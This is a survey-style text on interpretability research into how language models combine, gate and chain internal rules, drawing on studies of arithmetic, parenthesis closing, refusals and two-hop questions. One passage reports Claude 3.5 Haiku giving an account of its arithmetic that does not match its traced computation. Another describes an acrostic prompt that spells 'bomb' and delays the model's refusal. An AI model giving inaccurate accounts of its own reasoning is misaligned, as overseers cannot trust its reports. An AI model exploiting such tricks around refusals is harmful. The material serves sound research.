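A team at Anthropic found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic*, one pathway estimates the size of a sum and another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway combines a number near 36 with one near 60 and promotes results near 92. The second detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9 and looks up the last digit of their sum, 5, which together with the estimate gives 95.

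The team then suppressed the internal signal for the final 6. The rough pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the signal for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. These results support two separable pathways, but they don't let us predict each error exactly. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the traced computation.

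The team traced the sum through *features* rather than neurons. Features are the parts of a substitute network, trained to imitate the model's MLPs, and are easier to interpret. The substitute may make the two pathways look neater than they are in the original model. Still, suppressing the features in the original model changed its answers roughly as expected from the trace, and the rules resemble those that Nikankin and colleagues found in raw neurons.

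The features also show that a rule for one narrow computation can apply in many contexts. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of references. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, it helps predict 1995 as the year of publication. When the team replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

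Because outputs are added together, a useful intermediate result can compete with the final answer. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push directly towards the output 9 while also feeding the steps that lead to 27. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 27 because other features, which detect that a multiplication follows, favour the longer computation. If those features were weaker, the model might answer 9.

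### When wrong rules outweigh right ones

In 2024, people noticed that several leading chatbots often chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The mistake drew attention because the same systems could solve much harder problems. Interference between rules is a plausible explanation. In dates, software versions and numbered sections, 9.11 comes after 9.8, and in ordinary counting, 11 comes after 8. Rules from these contexts could add to the score for 9.11 while a correct rule for decimals adds to the score for 9.8. But we can't confirm this from the answer alone, because a model with no working rule for decimals would make the same mistake.

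Closing parentheses in computer code is a better test, because researchers can check each component's contribution against the correct answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) studied seven models: four sizes of GPT-2 (the smallest with 124 million parameters), CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each prompt is an unfinished line of Python, such as "print(str(str(123", and the model has to close every open parenthesis. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so they have to choose among four tokens. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two. Most did badly on three and four, and all the GPT-2 models scored 0% on four.

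To measure a component's accuracy, the team applied the logit lens to that component's output alone. They counted the component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as each of the other three tokens. Most components with high accuracy were that accurate on only one of the four tasks. In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on exactly one task, and six did so on exactly two.

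One CodeLlama head, L30H0 (head 0 in layer 30), was right almost 100% of the time on all four tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison slightly favors the head, because its score considers only four tokens, while the full model chooses from its whole vocabulary. Even so, the model contains a reliable signal for the right answer on prompts where its output is wrong.

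Other components raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together. When its coefficient is positive, one neuron in layer 19 has the single closing parenthesis among the tokens it most suppresses, and both the triple and the quadruple among those it most promotes. When the prompt needs one parenthesis, the neuron's coefficient averages about −1.04, and the negative sign reverses these effects, promoting the right token. When the prompt needs four, the coefficient is about +1.29, which promotes the quadruple but also the triple. The sign of the coefficient cannot separate these two tokens because the neuron pushes both in the same direction.

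Rai and colleagues measured how common this is. They counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half of the component's highest score. *Recall* is how often a component promotes the right token when that token is needed, and *precision* is how often a token is right when the component promotes it. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. Correct answers therefore seem to depend on many components that favour the right token slightly more than its rivals. This leaves little margin when an unreliable component adds to the wrong token's score.

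### Turning up the reliable components

If unreliable components are drowning out reliable ones, amplifying the reliable ones should help. Rai and colleagues built a method for this, RASTEER. It ranks components by how many of the four tasks they do well on, then by a combination of precision and recall, and multiplies the output of the best ones by a factor α between 1.1 and 2. If we count only direct contributions, the gap between the right token and a wrong one becomes

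new gap = old gap + (α − 1) × (the gap in the chosen components' own scores)

Suppose the wrong token is 3 points ahead, even though the chosen heads together contribute 4 points towards the right one. Multiplying their output by 1.5 adds 2 points, which leaves the wrong token ahead. Multiplying it by 1.8 adds 3.2 points and corrects the answer.

In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis tasks. Amplifying up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the four-parenthesis task. Amplifying neurons raised accuracy much less, perhaps because a neuron can distinguish so few cases. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%, so the model has more than one way to reach the correct answer.

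Amplifying a head can lower accuracy even if that head does necessary work earlier in the computation. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five of these earlier heads reduced it to 4%.

The gains in arithmetic were smaller and less consistent. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, the largest improvement. Llama 3 8B gained 2 points on addition. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction.

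The team used correct answers to choose which heads to amplify and by how much, so the result does not show that GPT-2 XL had the ability to close four parentheses all along. Selecting from 1,200 heads could in principle assemble a skill that the model did not have, much as a linear probe can combine information that the model never uses together. The prompts make this easier because within each task they differ only in the three-digit number, so a head that reacts only to the length of the line could look like one that counts parentheses.

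Several features of the method and its results limit this worry. RASTEER scales the chosen heads by one common factor instead of fitting a separate weight to each, and it leaves the model's output matrix unchanged. It uses the same heads and factor for all four tasks, so the intervention can't supply the count for a particular prompt. Amplification did nothing for addition in GPT-2 XL, which suggests that having labels is not enough for it to create a skill. L30H0 was also already accurate before the intervention.

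These results suggest that the heads already carried enough information to choose the right token, in a form the output matrix could use, but that other contributions outweighed it, which fits the definition of interference. They do not show that the models had a general ability to balance parentheses in real code. Amplifying 20 heads raised Llama2's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 11.6% to 17.1%, but CodeLlama's score fell slightly and Pythia's barely changed. A useful control would apply the same selection procedure to a false rule, such as always closing one parenthesis too few. If that worked equally well, the repair's success would be due more to the selection procedure than to anything the models had learned about parentheses.

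### Two rules from the same prompt

Competing rules can come from the prompt as well as from training. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models worked examples that used an unknown operator and asked them to apply it to a new pair of numbers. Most of the examples followed one rule, such as addition, but the answer in a single corrupted example followed another, such as multiplication.

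The tests covered four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on this task and on a second one with made-up words. A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. The effect persisted even with seven correct examples and only one corrupted one. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of the answers that the corruption turned from right to wrong followed the corrupted rule, so most of these errors were not random.

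Linear probes detected both rules in the middle layers, but the logit lens showed a preference only late in the network. When the team asked for the name of the rule, the correct rule's logit-lens probability near the output was 53% with clean examples and 39% with one corrupted example. The corrupted rule's probability rose from 0 to 22%. Both rules were thus active in the same forward pass, and both contributed to the final scores.

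Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads whose outputs shifted most from the correct rule toward the corrupted one when an example was corrupted. They found these *susceptible heads* mainly in late layers. Ablating five of them improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on corrupted prompts by a relative 10%, while ablating random heads made it worse. In the other three models, the gains were about 1 to 4%, and several were within the margin of error. The heads cause part of the problem, at least in the smallest model, but removing them leaves most of it.

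This is less clearly interference than the parentheses case, because the prompt contains some evidence for the corrupted rule, so some support for it is reasonable. The fault is that one example can outweigh several that contradict it.

### Does the description hold for models in general?

Some researchers think that bags of heuristics explain nearly everything language models do. Their best evidence comes from arithmetic. In Pythia, Nikankin and colleagues found that the finished model's heuristics had emerged gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier, more systematic method. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost no feature represented the complete answer to an addition problem until the last layers. Supporters add that later rules can use the outputs of earlier ones, so enough simple rules in enough layers may produce what looks like careful reasoning.

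A common objection is that this hypothesis could describe any computation, since a single neuron is a simple function and every forward pass combines many of them. Knowing that the parts are simple also doesn't explain the whole, just as a list of a computer's logic gates doesn't explain what the computer does. To be testable, the hypothesis has to limit how many rules contribute to an answer, how many inputs each rule may use or how widely each applies. The arithmetic study meets this standard because it predicts which prompts the model will do worse on when particular neurons are removed, but the broader claim that all of a model's behaviour works this way does not yet meet it.

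Opponents can also point to results that look more systematic, such as the digit groups in *Modular Arithmetic*. Shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, provide another example. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it did unusually well on a shift of 13, the most common in online text, as one would expect from memorised patterns. But it also did better on shifts of one or two places than their rarity would suggest, which looks like a real procedure that becomes less reliable with each step. A supporter of heuristics can reply that a rule for moving one letter forward, which the model can repeat only a few times, would give the same result, so the two sides disagree here mostly about terminology.

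*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts from the task instead of the neurons. It defines several candidate rules for comparing quantities and tests how well each predicts a model's choices, including after interventions on the model's internal activations. The paper acknowledges that the same model may also use exact computation, which its methods can't rule out.

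The two rough rules in the worked example form a correct algorithm for addition if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the number nearest the estimate with the right last digit is then always the right answer. Keeping the estimate within 5 gets harder as the numbers grow, because the allowed error is about 5% for a sum near 90 but only about half a percent for a sum near 900. A model could therefore use the same two rules on every problem and succeed reliably on small numbers but fail on larger ones.

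Adding scores works well when rules combine by AND, as in the addition example, where the answer must have both the right size and the right last digit. A model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Since e^(x+y) = e^x × e^y, adding two rules' scores multiplies their effects on the probability. A rule that takes 10 points off an answer's score divides its odds by about 22,000, so a single rule can exclude an answer even if other rules raise its score.

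Other rules are alternatives and combine by OR. A sentence can follow the rules of French or those of English, but it shouldn't have to follow both. Memorisation is the extreme case, where every sum has its own entry and only one entry is relevant at a time. Rules that combine by AND apply to every input and so tend to generalise, whereas each OR rule covers only its own cases. "Bag of heuristics" can refer to either kind, but a bag of AND rules may come close to a general method, while a bag of OR rules is closer to a lookup table.

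Adding scores produces OR only in special cases. For example, one set of rules might subtract 46 points from every letter outside the Russian alphabet, and another might subtract 46 points from every letter outside the English one. Each letter then loses 46 points exactly once, so the penalties cancel when letters are compared and both alphabets remain possible. But alternative sets of rules usually conflict over the same answers, and a plain sum mixes their scores. If this explains the 9.11 error, the rules for decimals and dates were alternatives, and the model needed a way to switch off the date rules.

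## Circuits that decide which computation is used

Training can produce a switch between alternative rules, such as those for decimals and dates, even though engineers do not build one into ordinary language models. This is possible because several standard parts of a transformer can act as gates.

### Parts that can act as gates

The most literal gate is a multiplication inside the MLP. In many current models, including Llama 3, each neuron has two input patterns instead of one. If x is the incoming vector and gₙ and uₙ are the two patterns of neuron n, its coefficient is

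cₙ = φ(gₙ·x) × (uₙ·x)

The function φ is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. For the whole layer,

MLP(x) = W_out [φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

The rows of W_gate and W_up are the patterns, the columns of W_out are the neurons' output vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose uₙ matches digits after a decimal point and gₙ matches signs that the text is about quantities. In a list of software versions, the digits may match uₙ well, but φ(gₙ·x) is near zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing. GPT-2 has only one pattern per neuron, so context can turn a neuron off only by weakening the match with that pattern.

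Attention weights can act as gates too, because they select what a head reads. A head computes a *query* vector at the position that receives the information and a *key* vector at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the larger that position's weight. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. A position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

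A feature can also inhibit another by writing a vector that lowers the second feature's match. If the second feature is on by default, the model gives a default response unless something turns that feature off.

Finally, the prompt can produce a *task representation*, a vector that stands for the operation to perform. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Antonym features become active in its middle layers when a prompt asks for the opposite of "small". When the team suppressed these and activated synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt, whether that was English, French or Chinese.

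The swap worked only when the team raised the synonym features well above their normal level (to about six times that level in the reported runs), so these features are probably only part of what sets the task. The antonym features also seem to act partly by changing which positions attention heads attend to, and the team's method does not trace this effect.

### How a half-open gate reverses an answer

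Suppose the decimal rule adds 3 units of support for 9.8 and the date rule adds 2 units for 9.11. If a gate multiplies the decimal rule's output by g, then 9.8 leads by 3g − 2. With the gate fully open (g = 1), 9.8 leads by 1 unit. At g = 0.5, the decimal rule adds only 1.5 units, so 9.11 leads by half a unit. The answer changes from 9.8 to 9.11 when g falls below 2/3.

| Gate on decimal rule | Gate on date rule | Units for 9.8 | Units for 9.11 | Answer |
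|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 9.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.8 |

Halving the strength of the decimal rule does no harm if the date rule weakens as well. The answer depends on each rule's strength relative to its competitors, so measuring one gate is not enough to predict it.

A half-open gate also falls between gating failure and interference. The decimal rule is partly engaged, but the date rule, which is wrong here, outweighs it, and that sounds like interference. Comparing the gate with its value on similar questions that the model gets right can help separate the two. If the gate is normally near 1 and drops to 0.5 on this question, the failure is in the gate. If it is 0.5 everywhere and the model succeeds only when no date rule is active, interference is the better description.

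### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Models that solve "44 + 22 =" often fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested whether this happens because the models don't activate the circuit they use for digits. They gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian.

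To find each model's numeric circuit, the team paired every problem with a version that had the opposite signs, such as 44 − 22. They estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last token contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they used *attribution patching*, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, or how strongly a tiny change in its activation would shift the preference. The numeric circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits.

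The scores use the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the method needs no answer key. For each problem in words, the team added up the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit and called the sum the problem's *loading*.

Problems that a model solved usually had higher loadings than those it failed. Loading correlated significantly with correctness in 12 of 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Accuracy was close to zero at low loadings. It was higher at high loadings, but success was still uncertain, so an inactive circuit predicts failure more reliably than an active one predicts success. The toy calculation has the same asymmetry, since an open gate does not help if a competing rule is strong enough.

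A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in correctness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness about as well as loading did in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Loading still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as probes trained to predict correctness.

How well the circuit predicted success depended on the problems used to find it. When the team rebuilt Llama's numeric circuit using only problems written in digits that the model had answered incorrectly, the loading predicted almost nothing. When they balanced the samples so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct, a circuit from any format predicted success in all the others. This suggests that the formats draw on a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees. Naganna and colleagues reached a similar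 conclusion about equations, word problems and code.

De Varda and colleagues also ran a causal test. They gave each model the opposite-sign version of each problem, written in words, and replaced the numeric circuit's activations with those from the original problem in the same language. This shifted the model's preference back towards the original answer, generally more so on problems the model had solved. The link between the size of the shift and whether the model had solved the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and stronger than for random neurons.

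So the circuit has more influence on the output when the model is right. But the test does not turn wrong answers into right ones or identify a gate. An arithmetic circuit might stay idle because nothing switched it on, which would be a gating failure, or because the model never assembled "cuarenta y cuatro" into 44 and passed it to the last token, which would be a chaining failure. Both would produce low loading.

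### A default response and what turns it off

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer gate in the way Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions it cannot answer. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model apologised. Features active in almost any conversation with a user switch on the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity.

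For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the default, and the model answers "Basketball". When the team activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing these features on the Jordan question produced an artificial gating failure, in which the model had the fact but sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

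The gate also misfires without intervention. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For the less famous researcher Josh Batson, none of these features were active, and the model declined without intervention.

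The features therefore seem to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall rather than whether an answer is true. In the Karpathy case, the refusal step failed to engage, which allowed the model to answer even though it could not recall a title.

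The same team traced a refusal that came too late. A prompt asked Haiku to join the initials of four words, which spelled "bomb", and to explain how to make one. Haiku refuses this request when asked directly, but here it wrote the word and started to answer before it stopped. Features for bombs and for how-to requests were active, but they mostly did not activate the features for harmful requests. When the team activated a feature for *making* a bomb at the word "bomb", the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. This fits the definition of a gating failure well, because the refusal circuit works on the direct request and an intervention can switch it on here.

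These experiments change the model's behaviour, so they are much stronger evidence than a correlation. But they needed unusually strong interventions, ten times the normal activation in the bomb example, and some did not work. Activating the unfamiliar-name features, for example, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The team describes the circuit as only part of the explanation, and its tracing method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

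### The last MLP of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes the final MLP of GPT-2 Small as a routing program carried out by 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens, and each responds to a different sign of ordinary text, such as a clause that continues or a concrete name or date. The other 20 form an "exception handler". Some promote common words such as "the" and "in", some suppress wrong candidates, and some respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs. One neuron, N2123, is strongly active on about 11% of tokens and indicates when the exception handler is in use.

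The number of active consensus neurons predicts whether this MLP helps. The MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven are active, and lowers it by 0.020 when all seven are. It switches from helping to harming between four and five active neurons.

Setting N2123 to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%, so the neuron does not seem to act as the gate it resembles. Balogh calls it diagnostic and not causal, comparing it to a vote counter whose removal does not change the election. Removing all 20 exception neurons raises perplexity by only 2.1%. Every token still passes through the MLP, including those on which the MLP does harm.

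The consensus pattern may also arise simply because the seven neurons are active when earlier layers have already made a good prediction, which leaves this MLP little to improve. Before it runs, the model's top prediction has an average probability of 0.249 when all seven neurons are active and 0.057 when none are. Under this explanation, Balogh's measurements would show when correction is useful without identifying anything that controls whether the MLP corrects the prediction.

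Balogh also tested neurons that an earlier method had identified as storing facts. Zeroing the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. In this layer, those neurons seem to mask facts that attention has already supplied, which is closer to interference than to gating. These results all come from one layer of a very small model run on encyclopaedia text. Balogh found nothing comparable in the other 11 layers and predicts, but has not tested, that deeper models have the same structure in their last layer.

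### When training produces a gate

Small models built for a single task allow a more complete test. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained two-layer transformers with two attention heads per layer and no MLPs on a task that psychologists use to study working memory. The model reads a sequence of entries such as "store, register 0, symbol 5". For each entry, it must judge whether the symbol matches the one in that register. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is "store", and the register stays unchanged if it is "ignore".

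The task needs an *input gate*, which controls what goes into memory, and an *output gate*, which controls what comes out. In the trained model, the first layer gathers each entry's instruction, register and symbol at one position. The key that the second layer computes there acts as the input gate. Keys of "store" entries received 87% of the second layer's attention, while keys of "ignore" entries received 0.4%. The query acts as the output gate because it determines which register's contents the model reads.

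To test this, the team changed "store" to "ignore" in the second layer's key for one entry and left everything else alone. Attention moved away from that entry in every test. When they changed the register in the query, attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register.

Training produced each of these gates only when the task could not be solved well without it. In one control task, each register had its own set of symbols and the "ignore" entries had another, so a model could succeed by learning which symbols belonged where. Models trained on this task developed neither gate. In a second version, the registers still had separate symbols, but the same symbol could occur with "store" or "ignore", and models learned the input gate but not the output gate.

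Models trained on the full task, with some pairings of symbol and register held out, were later 99.7% accurate on those pairings. Models trained on the control tasks were 77% and 89% accurate on new pairings, although they had performed perfectly on the task they were trained on.

Even training on the full task did not guarantee that a model would learn a gate. Of 20 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, 5 reached 100% accuracy and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Several of the imperfect models did badly on tests for gates. The best obvious shortcut that Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) tried in the first version of the study was to answer "same" if the symbol had ever been stored in that register. It reached only 80%, so these models must have used something better.

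The result shows that ordinary attention can learn a gate, and that a model can score above 94% without a reliable one. It does not show that large language models have gates of this kind. If they learn in a similar way, they would probably lack gates where the training text nearly always pairs a rule with the same kind of content, because they could rely on that pairing until a question paired the rule with different content.

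### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adds gates to a model as a measuring tool. Each gate multiplies one attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The researchers keep the model's own weights fixed and adjust these numbers until the model predicts the correct text in a dataset as well as possible. The gates are not part of the original model, and each has the same value for every prompt in the dataset, so a gate that settles near zero does not mean that the model itself ever turns that head down.

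A gate might end up near 1 either because the task needs the head or because the head makes no difference. To tell these cases apart, the team fits the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0.

| Class of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | Performance falls |
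| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | Little change |

The team applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating on syntax and commonsense questions, and just over half were on mathematics. Removing heads one after another changed performance in the predicted directions.

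However, a head's class often changed when the team repeated the fit with a different random seed. Over ten fits, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering at least once, but very few did so every time. In mathematics, 18 to 38% of heads were always facilitating, depending on the model, and at most 1.3% were always interfering. One reason is that when two heads supply the same information, a fit can keep either one and drop the other. "Interfering" therefore describes a head's effect alongside a particular set of other heads, not a fixed property of the head.

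Contrastive gating, a second version of the method, bears more directly on how a model selects a computation. A prompt can specify a task, such as giving antonyms, with ten worked examples or with a written instruction. Nam and colleagues looked for gates that would make Llama 3.2 3B fail with examples but still succeed with instructions. They fitted the gates on five word tasks, including antonyms and translation, and tested them on a sixth.

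Accuracy with examples fell to zero on the sixth task, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. Gates could also remove instruction-following and leave learning from examples mostly intact. For singular and plural forms, they cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Removing learning from examples on the same task was less selective, as it also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. So the heads that identify a task are partly separate from those that carry it out, to a degree that depends on the task.

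*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same kind of fitted gates and classes to find and adjust heads behind overconfident errors.

### Separate controls or separate triggers

This evidence may mean that models contain control circuits that are separable from the rules they govern. Some part of the model would represent "find the opposite" or "treat these as decimals", and that representation would determine which rules the model applies. Alternatively, there may be no controller, and each rule may have its own trigger, as each heuristic neuron in the arithmetic studies has its own input pattern. The triggers together would then determine which computation the model uses.

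The two can coexist. Suppose the vector that reaches an MLP is the sum of a content part x and a task part t. The match with neuron n's gate pattern is then

gₙ·(x + t) = gₙ·x + gₙ·t

Suppose the content "9.11 and 9.8" gives both a decimal neuron and a date neuron a match of 1. If t adds 2 to the decimal neuron's match and subtracts 3 from the date neuron's, the totals are 3 and −2, so only the decimal neuron contributes much. A single vector has made the selection, but it does so through each neuron's own trigger. The disagreement is therefore about whether models have a t that researchers can change without changing x, and how many rules respond to it.

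The antonym experiment is the best evidence that the operation, the word and the language can sometimes be changed independently. The same synonym features worked in three languages, and replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Contrastive gating also suggests this kind of independence, since the fitted gates worked on a task that the researchers had not used to find them.

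*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) offers broader support. Researchers at Anthropic identified a small set of internal representations of concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and found that many of the model's circuits read from and write to them. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. A shared medium like this would give a control signal a way to reach many rules, though it is not itself evidence of a controller.

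The bomb example, by contrast, suggests a narrow trigger, because the refusal depended on features for that specific request and signals about bombs in general hardly affected it. The unstable classes in causal head gating are also evidence against a clear division between controllers and rules. In GPT-2 Small, the neuron that looked most like a switch had almost no effect.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter model to edit strings and isolated a circuit for each of ten operations. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, with 90% accuracy, but the circuit for copying never repeated one correctly, although repeating is just copying twice. The repeat circuit evidently includes much of what copying needs, plus something more, which might be a control that starts the second copy or a different way of doing the whole edit.

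If a separate control selects the operation, damaging it should make a model carry out the wrong operation competently, such as subtracting correctly when the question asks for a sum. Repairing it should fix many rules at once. If selection depends on separate triggers, failures should vary more from rule to rule. A new wording might reactivate the rule for one pair of digits but not the rule for another, and no single intervention would restore them all.

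Most of the direct evidence on naturally occurring wrong answers is still correlational. De Varda and colleagues' main result is a correlation, and their patching test measures how much a circuit influences an answer but does not correct the answer. Balogh's account rests mainly on which neurons are active together. Soni and colleagues established cause and effect, but in models with four attention heads. Lindsey and colleagues did so in a commercial model, but only for a few selected prompts. In the Karpathy and bomb examples, they changed a response that was already wrong before they intervened, but both examples concern refusals, and neither shows a closed gate blocking a correct answer to a factual or arithmetic question.

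An experiment on arithmetic could test this more directly. A researcher would take a sum that a model solves in digits but fails in words. Into the model's run on the worded version, they would copy only the activity that represents "add", taken from a sum with different numbers and a different total. If the model then gave the right total, the copied activity would be unlikely to have supplied it, and the model would have had a working addition circuit and lacked only the signal to use it. If the patch failed, either the rules have separate triggers or the numbers never reached them.

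## Chaining two steps within one forward pass

In a chaining failure, the model has a working rule for a later step but doesn't apply it because the result of an earlier step never reaches it. The best-known explanation was proposed in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, the model works out the bridge entity, which is the result of the first step, only after the layers that could have used it have already run.

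### From a song to a spouse

Biran and colleagues studied six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity in this example is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. Two token positions matter most: "Imagine", where the description of the performer ends, and "is", where the model produces its answer.

The team used Patchscopes to find out what a vector encodes. This method copies the vector into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues from the copied vector by writing about John Lennon, the vector encoded him. Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers where the logit lens does not yet rank its name highly.

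The team removed questions that a model could still answer with the song title or the word "performer" left out, because a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono may just associate the two names. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each part correctly.

For correct answers, the computation had three stages. Lennon first became readable at "Imagine", on average between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers. Information then moved to "is", mostly in the middle layers. Part of the evidence for this is that blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time often changed the answer. Finally, Yoko Ono became readable at "is", on average between layers 13 and 17. The 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, followed the same order. On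 average, the bridge became readable at layer 27 and the answer at layer 31.

### Why the order of layers matters

Each layer has its own weights, so a model that can retrieve a fact in layer 10 may not be able to retrieve it in layer 20. Suppose a 32-layer model can turn an author's name into a birth year only in layers 8 to 18. If the question names John Boyne, the name is available from the start. If the question gives only the title of one of his books, the model first has to retrieve his name at the title's tokens and then move it to the final token.

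If the name emerges in layer 9 and an attention head copies it in layer 13, the second lookup can still happen. But if the title is obscure and the name emerges only in layer 15, the head in layer 13 has nothing to copy. A head in layer 20 could copy the name, but by then the model has passed the layers that hold the birth year. The model can retrieve each fact separately, but it can't retrieve them in the order the question requires.

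Writing the name out removes this constraint, but adding more tokens after the title does not. A head in layer 13 can read only what earlier positions contain at the input to layer 13, not what they will contain in layer 20.

Biran and colleagues found some direct evidence that the first step finishes late when models fail. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 11.9 on average for failed questions, compared with 8.9 for correct ones. Information also moved to the final token earlier on failed questions, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2, so on average the transfer came before the bridge entity was readable. The differences were smaller in the other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier on failed questions. The averages therefore support the explanation only weakly, and the stronger evidence comes from an intervention.

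### Sending a late result back

If a result arrives too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. The team called this *back-patching*. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong and record the vector at one token position in a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Start a new run on the same question.
3. At an earlier layer, such as layer 6, replace the vector at the same position with the recorded one.
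4. Let the model finish the run and write its answer.

The recorded vector then passes a second time through the layers in between. A name that emerged in layer 15 is now present in layer 6, before the layers that can look up facts about it. The model's weights do not change, and the researcher does not need to know the bridge entity.

The team tried this separately at the end of the first step ("Imagine") and at the final token ("is"). The table gives the share of failed questions for which at least one pair of layers, one later and one earlier, produced the right answer.

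| Model | Possible layer pairs | Failed questions tested | Rescued at end of first step | Rescued at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages don't show how much back-patching would improve a model's accuracy in use, because the best pair can differ from question to question and finding it requires knowing the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that the method is not a practical way to answer questions. The 100% of correct answers that the method "kept" also means little, since an answer counted as kept if at least one pair preserved it.

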